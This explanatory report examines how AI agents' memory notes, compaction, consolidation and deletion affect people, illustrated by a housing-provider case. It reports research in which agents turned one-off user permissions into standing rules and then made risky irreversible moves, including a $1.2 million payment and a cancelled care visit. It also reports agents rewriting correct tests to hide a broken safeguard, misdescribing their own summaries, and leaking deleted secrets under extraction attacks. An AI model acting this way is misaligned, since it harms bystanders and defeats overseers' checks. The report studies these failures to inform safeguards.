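In the main experiment, a scripted user asked for one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the user objected, for instance with "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. Combining the 20 chores with six versions of the objection gave 120 sessions per model. The agent then started a fresh session with the note, the raw transcript or nothing, and received a task with far higher stakes. In 200 of these tasks, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before going ahead if it looked around. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would expose the problem. A judge model rated the median stakes at 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The instructions for the later tasks still told the agent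 to be careful with irreversible actions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes without memory. With their own notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks. In one case, the user had said "go ahead, no need to check with me" about deleting some benchmark results, and the agent noted that this user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". When given a payment run of about $1.2 million and an unverified account, the agent sent the money in all ten trials with that note and never without it.

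The same note led an agent to cancel a home care visit at which a woman was due to receive glaucoma drops. Her son would be there, but nobody had trained him to give the drops. She had no part in the conversation about benchmark results and could not have known that a memory of it affected her care.

These are the rates of unsafe action in the 100 everyday (non-coding) tasks where the agent should have asked:

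| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 3% | 5% |

Transcripts usually raised the rate less than notes did, but across all the high-stakes tasks they still raised it to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Their effect was closest to that of notes when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as already reviewed, one of which was wrong. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain why. The transcript results are discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the problem by improving how agents write, because even a perfectly faithful record led agents to overreach.

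Liang and colleagues then rated each instruction and the note it produced on a scale from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (a general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting others). Of 599 notes written by the five Claude models, 93.0% were broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of notes stated a standing rule.

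Checking the wording of notes and narrowing the broad ones may not be enough to prevent harm, because the ratings did not consistently predict it. Notes rated 2 or lower still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes rated 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes, only 15% of which stated a standing rule, but these still affected later tasks in most settings. Wording still matters somewhat. When the memory file already held a long profile of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%.

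Narrowing "unreliable payer" to "late in March" improves the note about a tenant, but does not guarantee that the agent will treat the tenant better. Liang and colleagues recommend auditing the agent's behaviour after any fix, as well as reading the text. A tenants' association could ask the provider to give the agent the corrected note along with requests that the note should not affect, and to report how it responds.

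The trap also affects judgments, which are closer to what a housing agent does. After users who had suffered from careless feedback asked for rigour, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Fable 5, the strongest model tested and the most resistant in the table above, reported flaws in 54%. After users in distress asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%.

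In a third set of experiments, agents correctly repaired ten outdated software tests and took notes. They then encountered a correct test that was failing because a safeguard was broken. With its notes, Sonnet 5 rewrote the test to hide the fault in 82% of episodes, compared with 3% with no memory and under 1% with transcripts of the same ten repairs. Almost all of the damage in these experiments therefore came from the agent's own summary of the repairs.

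These results do not measure how often the trap affects real users. The interactions were scripted, and every later task was designed to fall outside the note's scope. The notes also loaded automatically, whereas a deployed agent retrieves a few entries from a large store. Five of the six models come from Anthropic. The experiments covered only preferences and procedures, so a damaging description of a person might work differently.

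Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. They also suggest having the scaffold ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. In the housing case, the note might read, "In March, gave notice that one payment would be late, with a reason." This keeps the scope and leaves out the mother's illness.

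### Compaction during a session

A memory note covers what the agent picked out, whereas compaction acts on the whole conversation, usually without the agent's involvement. In Waites's version, a separate program tracks the agent's token use. When the count passes a threshold, the program pauses the agent, copies its context window, has a language model summarise the copy, replaces the original with the summary and resumes the agent.

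AI companies now sell compaction as a service. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's server. The developer's code can request a summary at a natural boundary, such as after a certain number of support tickets, or the server can produce one automatically when the input reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold, which must be at least 50,000 tokens. The most recent messages can stay word for word. Compaction saves space and also helps maintain the quality of a model's responses, which falls as a conversation grows.

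A stakeholder can object to when an agent compacts. If the housing agent compacts after finishing with each tenant, it condenses a completed case, but if it compacts at a fixed number of tokens, it may do so during a dispute, after the tenant has explained the problem and before the agent has decided anything.

The summary instructions are a better target. Anthropic's default instruction for automatic compaction is to write down anything helpful for continuing the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings". That suits an agent writing software, but a tenant's reason for paying late is not a state, a next step or a learning, so a summary could leave it out and still follow the instruction. Developers can supply their own instructions, which replace the default completely. So the housing provider has either written the instruction or accepted the default, and it could add a line requiring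 the summary to keep any reason a person gives together with the fact it explains.

Compaction can also remove rules. If a provider tells its agent at the start of a session never to refuse a payment plan without human review, the summary may omit that instruction. Vaughan (2026), summarising research by others, describes a fix called constraint pinning, in which the scaffold reinserts a policy averaging about 47 tokens after each compaction. Agents that used it still completed 99% of the actions they were allowed to take.

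### Readable and encrypted summaries

Current commercial services differ on whether developers can read the result. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a block containing the summary, which the developer receives and passes back with later requests. OpenAI's service returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer stores this item and sends it back but cannot see what it preserved.

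In April, Vaughan (2026), in *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI*, reported that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, produced a plain-text summary when running another provider's model and an encrypted one when running OpenAI's own. Vercel, which relays requests to model providers, notes that Codex calls OpenAI's compaction service automatically. A developer who switches models could therefore lose the ability to read summaries without intending to.

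Encryption may leave the user's own messages readable. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation that says all the user's earlier messages are kept word for word, while the assistant's messages, its tool calls and their results go into the encrypted item. In the housing case, the tenant's sentence about the hospital would remain in plain text, but the tenant couldn't read the conclusion the agent drew from it, which is the part they would want to dispute. OpenAI's current guide says only that the new window can include items from the old one.

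OpenAI gives a privacy reason for this design, which is that the developer holds the encrypted item, so it is compatible with arrangements under which OpenAI retains none of a customer's data. But developers are losing control over the item's contents, because OpenAI has deprecated custom instructions for compaction. OpenAI also warns that on recent models, reusing a summary made with those instructions can cause later reasoning to drop out.

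Anthropic's summaries are easier to inspect, but the model sometimes carries forward more than the summary. If a developer keeps recent messages word for word, the model's earlier reasoning can stay attached to them. Anthropic encrypts that reasoning, partly because it can contain private information. Developers can read Anthropic's summaries, but neither service shows a summary to the person it describes.

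A proposed addition to the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them through, defines an optional field for an "unencrypted, user-displayable" summary that should faithfully represent what the agent retained. A service that returns only encrypted items would have nothing to put in this field.

An encrypted summary matters less if it lasts only an afternoon and the agent saves everything it keeps beyond the session in readable files. If an agent works in one continuous session for months, the encrypted summary is its long-term memory. A stakeholder could reasonably object to using encrypted compaction in such an agent for decisions about people, because even a well-meaning provider could not check what the agent had retained about them.

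### One summarising policy, rule by rule

A readable summary shows people what an agent produced on one occasion, but they need the agent's instructions for summarising to challenge the policy behind it. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) includes the instructions for its experimental agent, Hippocam, omitting only the examples.

Hippocam divides work into nested purposes, which one component tracks. When a purpose ends, a second component replaces the messages that served it with a short memory. A third condenses older memories together into a narrative of what the agent did and a list of facts, normally only after at least two new memories and about 16,000 tokens of older material have built up. The agent can still reopen the original messages, one layer at a time.

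Applied to the tenant's message in March, some of the rules would help and others could do harm:

| Rule, in paraphrase | Likely effect for the tenant |
|---|---|
| Quote supporting evidence word for word, with its source. | The March message survives if the agent concluded anything from it. |
| Do not draw conclusions that the agent did not draw. | The summary cannot turn one late month into a habit. |
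| Discard whatever establishes no fact for the current purpose. | The reason may go, if the purpose was only to record when rent will arrive. |
| Never narrate the user's motivation. | The reason may go again, since it is a motivation. |
| State facts about their subject, and not about how the agent learned them. | "The tenant told me that..." becomes a plain fact about the tenant. |
| Carry established facts forward without judging their worth again. | An unfair item that gets in once tends to stay, unless a later statement revises it. |
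| Label each fact good, bad or neutral. | A tenant's file could acquire a "bad" label. |

The agent's main instructions add to the risk by directing it not to treat a memory as less certain than tool output merely because the memory is written as prose. They also direct it to let a current observation override a memory, which would help the tenant if the payment records reached the context window.

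Zeng and colleagues tested these rules on benchmark tasks, where "never narrate the user's motivation" probably saves space and loses little useful information. The rule becomes questionable only when the notes are about people. That is a good reason to publish such policies, because a tenants' adviser with no technical training could quickly spot the problem.

Rules of this kind change what an agent remembers. When Zeng and colleagues removed the instructions that tie a summary to its purpose, the share of irrelevant filler that got into memory rose from 14% to 63%. In one restaurant scenario, the agent with the full rules remembered individual dishes and ordered one of them. Without the purpose-related rules, it remembered mainly the menu's categories and ordered a dish that wasn't on the menu. Each result comes from a single run. Zeng and colleagues also found cases where consolidation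 lost an update that it should have kept, so a written policy doesn't guarantee that the right information is retained.

### Consolidation across sessions

Consolidation across sessions often happens repeatedly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, from May 2026, tested the effect of this repetition using household tasks and science experiments in simulated worlds, online shopping, everyday apps, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. In each case, a model turned records of past attempts into written lessons, and an agent then worked with those lessons in its context window.

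Performance tended to rise and then fall. On the science tasks, it peaked after about 20 updates and declined through the hundredth. On the shopping tasks, agents succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

The clearest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through the set repeatedly and updated its lessons after each puzzle, always with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of them. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share it failed.) Some of the drop could be luck, since the experimenters picked puzzles the model had already solved. But when the model consolidated all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved 100%. In ten repeated runs on a set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten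 rounds of consolidation.

Stronger models and more freedom helped only partly. The experimenters gave a coding agent full control over its memory and ran it with four different models for 400 steps. All four improved at first, then declined by 10 to 22 points from their peak. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory, so memory can still help an agent even after its performance has declined from a peak.

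The paper attributes the problem to consolidation because the experience being consolidated was sound and stayed the same across comparisons. The same records gave better lessons when the model processed them all at once than in batches. Keeping the raw records was competitive with distilling them, though distilled lessons did better in a few cases. Input length does not explain the problem either, since padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

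A further experiment on the puzzles changed only what the model could do or see at each update:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons in place (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

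The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging component, though its figures show that letting the model see its old lessons while it writes new ones does almost as much damage. Allowing rewriting lowers the score by 20.8 points (from 64.0 to 43.2), and showing the old lessons lowers it by 20.0 (from 70.0 to 50.0). The second effect is more worrying for a tenant, because it suggests that an agent that reads "unreliable payer" before noting the next event may write a worse note about that event, even if it never changes the old entry. The tests used puzzles, so they can't show whether this happens with descriptions of people.

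The experimenters examined the failures and found lessons that pooled unrelated tasks, lessons that had lost the conditions under which they applied, and lessons that fitted only the exact cases already seen. Mixing different kinds of task in a batch sped up the decline. A tenant could therefore object to a provider consolidating many tenants' histories together, and ask it to process each separately. The tenant could also ask the provider to consolidate less often, to write each summary from original messages instead of earlier summaries, and to stop the agent from editing old entries in place.

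Agents cannot realistically give up consolidation altogether, because raw histories grow without limit. When Zeng and colleagues stopped their agent from condensing older memories and let it cut off old material to make room, its accuracy at choosing the right software tool fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. But the agent also needed the original messages. On questions about facts that had changed over a long history, it scored 41% when it could reopen them and 27% when it could not.

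Both papers therefore favour keeping the original records and layering summaries on top of them. In the tenant's case, the March message would still have been available in September to contradict "unreliable payer". But the provider would also still have held a stranger's medical history, which the 90-day deletion rule was meant to prevent.

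## How agents forget, and what survives deletion

The housing provider's 90-day rule deleted the tenant's explanation but left the judgment the agent had drawn from it. A different rule could have deleted the judgment and kept the explanation, so whoever sets the rules for forgetting decides which information matters and to whom.

### Six ways to forget

An expiry date removes an entry after a fixed time, whatever the entry contains. The assumption is that old information is no longer useful, or that keeping it has become unfair to someone. In the housing case, the expiry date protected the mother's privacy but disadvantaged the tenant.

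Decay lowers an entry's priority gradually. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes a system called MemoryBank, in which each entry has a retention score that falls exponentially with time and resets whenever the agent uses the entry. If the agent reads "unreliable payer" each time the tenant writes, that note's score keeps resetting, while the score of a message the agent never retrieves keeps falling. An entry's priority therefore depends on the agent's own retrieval habits. Ding and colleagues point out that a decayed record stays in the store, where the right query can still retrieve it.

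Eviction removes entries when the memory exceeds a size limit. Simple versions drop the oldest or least recently used entry. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead gives higher scores to entries that are specific, often used and linked to successful tasks. The deployer sets those tasks, so success for a housing provider's agent might mean low arrears.

Replacement substitutes a newer fact for an older one, on the assumption that the latest statement is the most accurate. The older fact may remain stored. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Kumiho, that keeps every revision and tags the current one so that ordinary searches skip the rest. Keeping old revisions helps an auditor, but not someone who wanted them deleted.

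Deletion on request prioritises the wishes of the person who asks. That person is usually a user, so the tenant could ask the agent to delete the March message, but the tenant's mother, who has no account, could not.

Finally, an agent can fail to retrieve something it still holds, as when "unreliable payer" outranks the tenant's payment records. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (2026) separates this failure from eviction because better search can recover an entry that is still in the store but not one that the agent has evicted.

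### Retention as a choice under a budget

*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes MaRS (Memory-Aware Retention Schema), a memory design that records a reason for everything it drops. This lets stakeholders "inspect and contest" the process, an opportunity Alqithami calls "procedural alignment".

MaRS stores each memory entry with a set of labels:

$$n_i = (c_i, t_i, \tau_i, s_i, w_i, \rho_i)$$

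Here $c_i$ is the content, $\tau_i$ the time of writing, $s_i$ a privacy sensitivity between 0 and 1, $w_i$ the cost in tokens and $\rho_i$ the provenance. The type $t_i$ can be episodic (an event), semantic (a general fact), social (a person or relationship) or task (a goal or deadline). The total cost of all entries has to stay within a budget $B$. When it doesn't, the agent has to choose what to drop, and most of the policies that Alqithami describes can use this score to do so:

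$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\hat{U}_i - \lambda s_i}{w_i}$$

$\hat{U}_i$ estimates how useful the entry will be, from features such as how recent it is, how often the agent uses it and how closely it relates to the current goal. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily sensitivity counts against an entry. Dividing by $w_i$ gives usefulness per token, and the entries with the lowest scores are removed first.

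MaRS adds a constraint called provenance closure, which forbids the agent from keeping a summary after deleting the entries it depends on. Under this rule, the agent could not have kept "unreliable payer" after deleting the March message. The design is not entirely consistent, because one of its policies replaces a group of events with a summary and keeps only links to the originals, and a link to a deleted message would not help the tenant.

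### A worked eviction

Suppose the housing agent holds five entries about the tenant, the budget is 60 tokens, and $\lambda = 0.5$. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Written | $\hat{U}$ | $s$ | $w$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers email | January | 0.30 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.050 |
| The tenant's message, word for word | March | 0.50 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.003 |
| "Unreliable payer" | June | 0.60 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.080 |
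| Itemised rent payments, all on time | August | 0.80 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.016 |
| Open repair request | September | 0.90 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.043 |

The tenant's message scores $(0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.9)/15 \approx 0.003$. The entries total 85 tokens, so the agent has to free at least 25. It drops the message first, which leaves 70, and then the payment record, which leaves 30. "Unreliable payer" has the highest score because it is short, so it survives while both pieces of evidence against it are deleted.

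Small changes to the policy produce different files:

- With $\lambda = 0$, sensitivity no longer counts. The message's score rises to 0.033, so the agent drops only the payment record and keeps the tenant's explanation, along with the mother's illness.
- With $\lambda = 0.5$ and provenance closure, the message has to stay as long as the June note depends on it. Again the agent drops only the payment record.
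- If the agent simply drops the oldest entries first, the email preference, the message and "unreliable payer" all go, which brings the total to exactly 60. The tenant is left with a clean payment record.

The crudest rule happens to give the tenant the best result here, but slightly different dates would reverse that. The example also shows that a score per token favours judgments, because they tend to be shorter than evidence. If the agent had recorded the payments in 12 tokens, the file would have totalled 57 tokens and the agent would not have had to delete anything.

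### A reason for each eviction

MaRS logs every change to memory, along with the policy in force and the entry's features and score. Its explain() function uses this log to report where an entry came from and why the agent kept or recently dropped it, for example "evicted due to low density and high sensitivity" (density is Alqithami's name for the score).

The software builds this reason from the same numbers that determined the eviction, so it is more trustworthy than one a model makes up when asked, as the agent in Waites's compaction test did. But the reason doesn't justify those numbers. The tenant could learn that the payment record had a low score without learning that its length was the cause, or why the provider set $\lambda$ at 0.5. A useful explanation would also include the features behind $\hat{U}$ and the change that would have saved the entry. Alqithami's benchmark used simulated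 users, so it can't show whether real people could use the output of explain() to challenge an eviction.

### How simple and random rules fared

That benchmark, FiFA (Forgetful but Faithful Agent), places 15 agents at a time in five kinds of scenario, such as a joint project or a crisis. Its composite score combines five measures: whether replies stay consistent (coherence, 25%), the share of goals completed (25%), the share of references to people that are correct (social recall, 20%), how often agents avoid a privacy violation when one is possible (15%), and performance per unit of cost (15%). Alqithami ran each policy with five budgets, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and ten random seeds.

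| Policy | What it drops | Composite | Coherence | Goals | Social recall | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drop | Entries chosen by lot | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| First in, first out | The oldest | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Priority decay | The least important per token | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.990 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | The longest unused | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
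| Hybrid | Stale entries, then unimportant and sensitive ones, with summarising in between | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0.730 |

A sixth policy, which only summarises, has no row in the results. In the paper's abstract, the hybrid policy ranks first with a composite score of about 0.911, but in the results it ranks last. The abstract's figure cannot be right for these runs, because no policy completed more than 8% of its goals, and even perfect scores on everything else would give a composite of only 0.77.

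Alqithami attributes random deletion's win partly to the measures used. Random deletion uses few resources, and social recall counts only the references that an agent chooses to make, so an agent that seldom mentions anyone can score perfectly. Alqithami also reports that giving more weight to completed goals favours the hybrid and priority policies. The published figures don't support this, since random deletion beat both policies on goals and coherence, although the differences in goals were small. Random deletion was weak only on privacy, where the differences between policies were within the noise. It may improve coherence by keeping an agent from returning to the same stale entries.

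Increasing the budget made little difference to any measure. Alqithami concludes that the choice of policy matters more than capacity, so a provider can't assume that more storage will fix a bad policy.

A provider also can't defend a deletion rule just by showing how carefully it weighs each entry. A tenants' association could ask how the rule compares with random deletion on the provider's own cases. Random deletion would be hard to accept for decisions about people, though, even if it performed well, because a tenant who asked why the payment record was gone would learn only that it had been chosen at random.

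### Counting successes

Another approach is to let results decide what to forget. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a measure called Memory Worth, which needs two counters for each entry. Whenever the agent retrieves entry $m$ and the task succeeds, the first counter, $h^+$, goes up. If the task fails, the second, $h^-$, goes up. (When the agent retrieves several entries at once, they share the credit or blame.) Memory Worth is the share of successes:

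$$\text{MW}(m) = \frac{h^+(m)}{h^+(m) + h^-(m)}$$

Keeping both counters, instead of just the ratio, shows how much evidence there is. An entry with 80 successes and 20 failures has the same worth as one with 8 and 2, but is a much safer basis for a decision. Simsek suggests treating entries with a worth below 0.4 as candidates for suppression or human review, and leaving alone those with too little evidence.

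Simsek proves that Memory Worth converges to

$$p^+(m) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid m \text{ retrieved})$$

provided that the agent keeps retrieving the entry, that its success rate with the entry stays stable, and that retrieval doesn't itself depend on how likely the task is to succeed. In a simulation that met these conditions, with 100 entries of known usefulness and 10,000 tasks, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness reached 0.89.

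However, $p^+$ measures how often success accompanies an entry, which can differ from how much the entry contributes. Suppose the note "this tenant needs things explained slowly" raises the agent's success rate in difficult cases from 20% to 35%. Its Memory Worth converges to 0.35, so the agent may suppress the note even though it nearly doubled the success rate. Simsek found this effect in a simulation where the most useful specialist entries came up only in hard tasks. Memory Worth's correlation with true usefulness fell to −0.33, so it tended to rank better entries lower. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14.

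Useless entries can also gain credit from useful ones. When Simsek's agent always retrieved a nearly worthless entry together with a very good one, both ended with a worth score of 0.49. Their scores began to differ only when the agent retrieved the good entry alone in about 30% of tasks. The same thing happened with real sentences and ordinary search software, where a general note on Python lists scored 0.77 on questions about reversing a list. The note didn't answer those questions, but the search kept returning it alongside one that did. The method did detect outdated information. Facts about Czechoslovakia fell from 0.97 to 0.17 after the questions changed to ones about the country's break-up.

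In the housing case, the definition of success would matter even more. If the provider counts a refused payment plan as a success because no arrears follow, the note "unreliable payer" would gain worth each time the agent used it to refuse someone, even though those refusals do harm.

Even with a fair definition, a task's outcome is a poor guide to what memory contributed. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) assessed individual uses of memory and found that 89 of 383 attempts in which memory helped still failed, while 5 of 16 in which it did harm succeeded. *Causal Memory Policy* proposes intervening on retrieval so that an experiment can identify an entry's usefulness. For example, a provider could sometimes withhold an entry at random and compare the results. A tenant could reasonably ask for such a test before the provider relies on a high score to keep a disputed note.

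### What remains after deletion

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of agent memory and warns that a task can succeed while a deleted fact still influences the answer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how useful an agent's memory is and how much it leaks. They hid invented codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in users' past conversations, then tried to extract them by asking for them directly, asking what the agent recalled about the user, and posing as developers who wanted a data dump. They measured leakage by the *adversarial extraction rate*, the share of codes that the agent repeats exactly, and usefulness by *personalization recall*, the share of ordinary questions about the user that it answers correctly.

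With one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, storing key facts instead of full conversations cut extraction of the codes from 73% to 29% and recall only from 57% to 52%. Summarising would probably protect a fact such as a parent's stay in hospital less well than it protected the codes. The codes were random strings, which a summary easily loses, whereas the agent could paraphrase a hospital stay, and its recall of facts of that kind hardly changed.

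Next, Chen and colleagues compared four ways of deleting the codes with no deletion at all. Their *Forgetting Residue Score* is the extraction rate after deletion, measured separately for each tier $t$ of memory (original records and summaries):

$$\text{FRS}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{AER}_t(M')\right]$$

where $M'$ is the memory after deletion and AER is the adversarial extraction rate. The table gives the score for the worse tier when Gemma stored key facts.

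| Procedure | Original record | Summary | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Original only | Code removed | Unchanged | 21% |
| Original, then new summary | Code removed | Rewritten from the cleaned text | 0% |
| Full purge | Code removed | Code removed, and any empty entry dropped | 0% |
| Redaction | Marker in place of the code | Marker in place of the code | 0% |

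The residue of about a fifth equals the rate with no deletion, so deleting the original did nothing to the summaries. Every procedure that also dealt with the summaries worked, so a provider has several effective options. However, the deletion test used only 50 conversations, could detect only exact repetition of a code, and didn't examine copies in caches.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control. For each secret, it compared an agent that had received and then deleted it with an otherwise identical agent that had never received it. When asked a single direct question, the first agent revealed the secret about two-thirds of the time, and the second never did. The high rate is unsurprising, since the "summary" in this test was a word-for-word copy of the original records. A more worrying experiment stored the three parts of a code in separate memory entries,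 with a public rule for combining them. The complete code appeared nowhere, yet three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Searching the store for the deleted text would therefore have found nothing, even though the agent could still produce it.

Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by deleting or rebuilding every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message. This worked because they had a complete record of each summary's sources, which a real agent may not have.

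Someone with access to the stored files can often recover more than someone who can only question the agent. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) simulated an attacker who obtained every file and all current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each entry had its own encryption key and deletion destroyed that key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the agent had copied the secrets into other entries. Ameur and colleagues also read the code of mem0, a widely used memory package, and found that its delete operation writes the old text into a history table.

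The proposed remedy computes the key of each derived entry from the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the original's key then makes every entry derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. With this method in place, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. It does not protect a secret that the user repeated in another message, or that someone copied out of the system before the key was destroyed.

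It also destroys a lot of memory drawn from messages that nobody deleted. If a summary draws on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the summary has a probability of about $(1-p)^f$ of surviving. When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has a 4% chance of being lost, and a summary based on a hundred has a 63% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% for notes based on four-message windows and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions, which often drew on more than a hundred messages. The agent can rebuild the lost summaries from the remaining messages with one model call per session. If a provider summarised many tenants' histories together, one tenant's deletion request could therefore delete notes about all the others, which is another reason to process each tenant separately.

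### "It should have forgotten" and "it should not have forgotten"

The tenant and the tenant's mother could make opposite complaints about the same message, and they would need different evidence. The mother could say the agent should have forgotten her illness, while the tenant could say it should have remembered the reason for the late payment.

The mother has to show that some rule or request called for deletion and that the information is still there or still affects what the agent does. She can start by questioning the agent, but a denial proves little. When Chen and colleagues posed as developers, GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code, whether or not its memory still contained one, because its training led it to refuse such requests. Saleh and colleagues found that their software recorded a failure when the agent's reply contained the secret but was in the wrong format. Better evidence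 would be a list of everything the agent derived from the message, a search of those items and any backups, and a comparison with an agent that never received the message. If the agent still produces the information and the comparison agent doesn't, deletion has failed.

In the invented case, the deletion worked as the provider intended, and the mother would probably lose this complaint because "unreliable payer" contains nothing about her.

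The tenant has to prove that a deleted entry once existed. A log of deletions would help, as would the tenant's own copy of the message. Instead of each entry's text, MaRS can store a hash, a short code computed from the text. If the hash of the tenant's copy matches one in the log, the provider can confirm that the agent once held that exact message, even though the text is gone. The wording must be identical, so this doesn't work for a summary the tenant never saw.

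The tenant also has to show that the loss mattered. The provider should first check whether the entry is gone, since an entry that is still in the store points to a fault in retrieval. The provider can then rerun the request for a payment plan several times with the missing message restored and several times without it. If the agent refuses just as often either way, forgetting the message did not cause the refusal.

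## What records can show about the process

A tenant who asks for the record behind the label "unreliable payer" could receive the entries that the agent holds today, the history of changes, or the policy. The history shows what wrote, rewrote or deleted each entry, and when. The policy is the set of instructions and code that determined those changes.

A provider can disclose any of these without the others, and companies currently disclose the contents more readily than the rest.

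### What current products show

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, which the model wrote mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on past chats since April 2025, and the company built a new memory system on that process in 2026. The process updates memories over time, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip that took place in July.

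Users review the result through a summary, which OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes as a high-level view that may omit details. They can type a correction or select "Don't mention this again", which makes later references less likely but leaves the original source in place. A list of sources sometimes appears under an answer, though it "may not show every factor that shaped a response". VentureBeat warned that the list gives businesses a second, incomplete record that could conflict with their own logs. The help page mentions version history only among the controls for saved memories, and only for some plans and platforms.

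OpenAI suggests chatting with the model for more detail, but this is a weak check, because Waites's agent confidently misdescribed its own summary. The new system is probably more useful than a list that goes out of date. But users could go through the old list item by item, and now they get a summary of something they can't see in full, though some can switch back.

Claude's users can see more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic began letting them view everything Claude remembers "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it. Claude leaves sensitive subjects such as health out of its memory unless the user opts in. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that criminal history and immigration status are excluded altogether. A similar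 rule in the housing agent would have protected the tenant's mother, but the agent could then have remembered a late payment without the reason for it.

The same update merged Claude's chat memory with that of Cowork, a desktop agent that carries out multistep jobs. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that context now passes between the two in both directions, but not to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A remark from a conversation can therefore guide an agent's work on an unrelated task. The text of the memory entry stays the same, so someone reading only that text would not notice that it now applies more widely.

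Developers can get a history as well. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that identifies the agent and session behind each memory, and lets developers return to an earlier version or redact one. Anthropic's reference page *Memory Versions* lists the commands for this and says the system records who performed each operation. According to i-SCOOP, versions are kept for 30 days, except recent ones, which are kept indefinitely. If the housing provider used this service, it would hold the history, and the tenant would have to ask for it. If the agent kept rewriting an entry, the June version might be gone by September.

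Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor combine automatically extracted memories with instruction files that developers can read and edit. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who used such agents. One of them opened Codex's memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of how the agent had carried out past tasks.

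### What a full record of one entry would contain

Product settings reflect what each company chose to build, so they are a poor guide to what a record ought to include. Ding and colleagues offer a more systematic list, with six questions to ask about every stored item. Here they are for the housing case:

| Property | Question | Answer for "unreliable payer" |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the item to influence an action? | Nobody approved it as grounds for refusing a payment plan. |
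| Scope | Which user, task, tool, period or group may use it? | The evidence concerned one month's rent, but the entry has no limit. |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace, expire or lock it? | No rule says how many punctual payments would change it. |
| Provenance | Which source, time and transformation produced it? | The June rewriting did, from a message that no longer exists. |
| Recoverability | Can the provider undo what followed from it? | Only if it can find the decisions that relied on the entry. |
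| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | It reads as a description, but the agent used it as a policy. |

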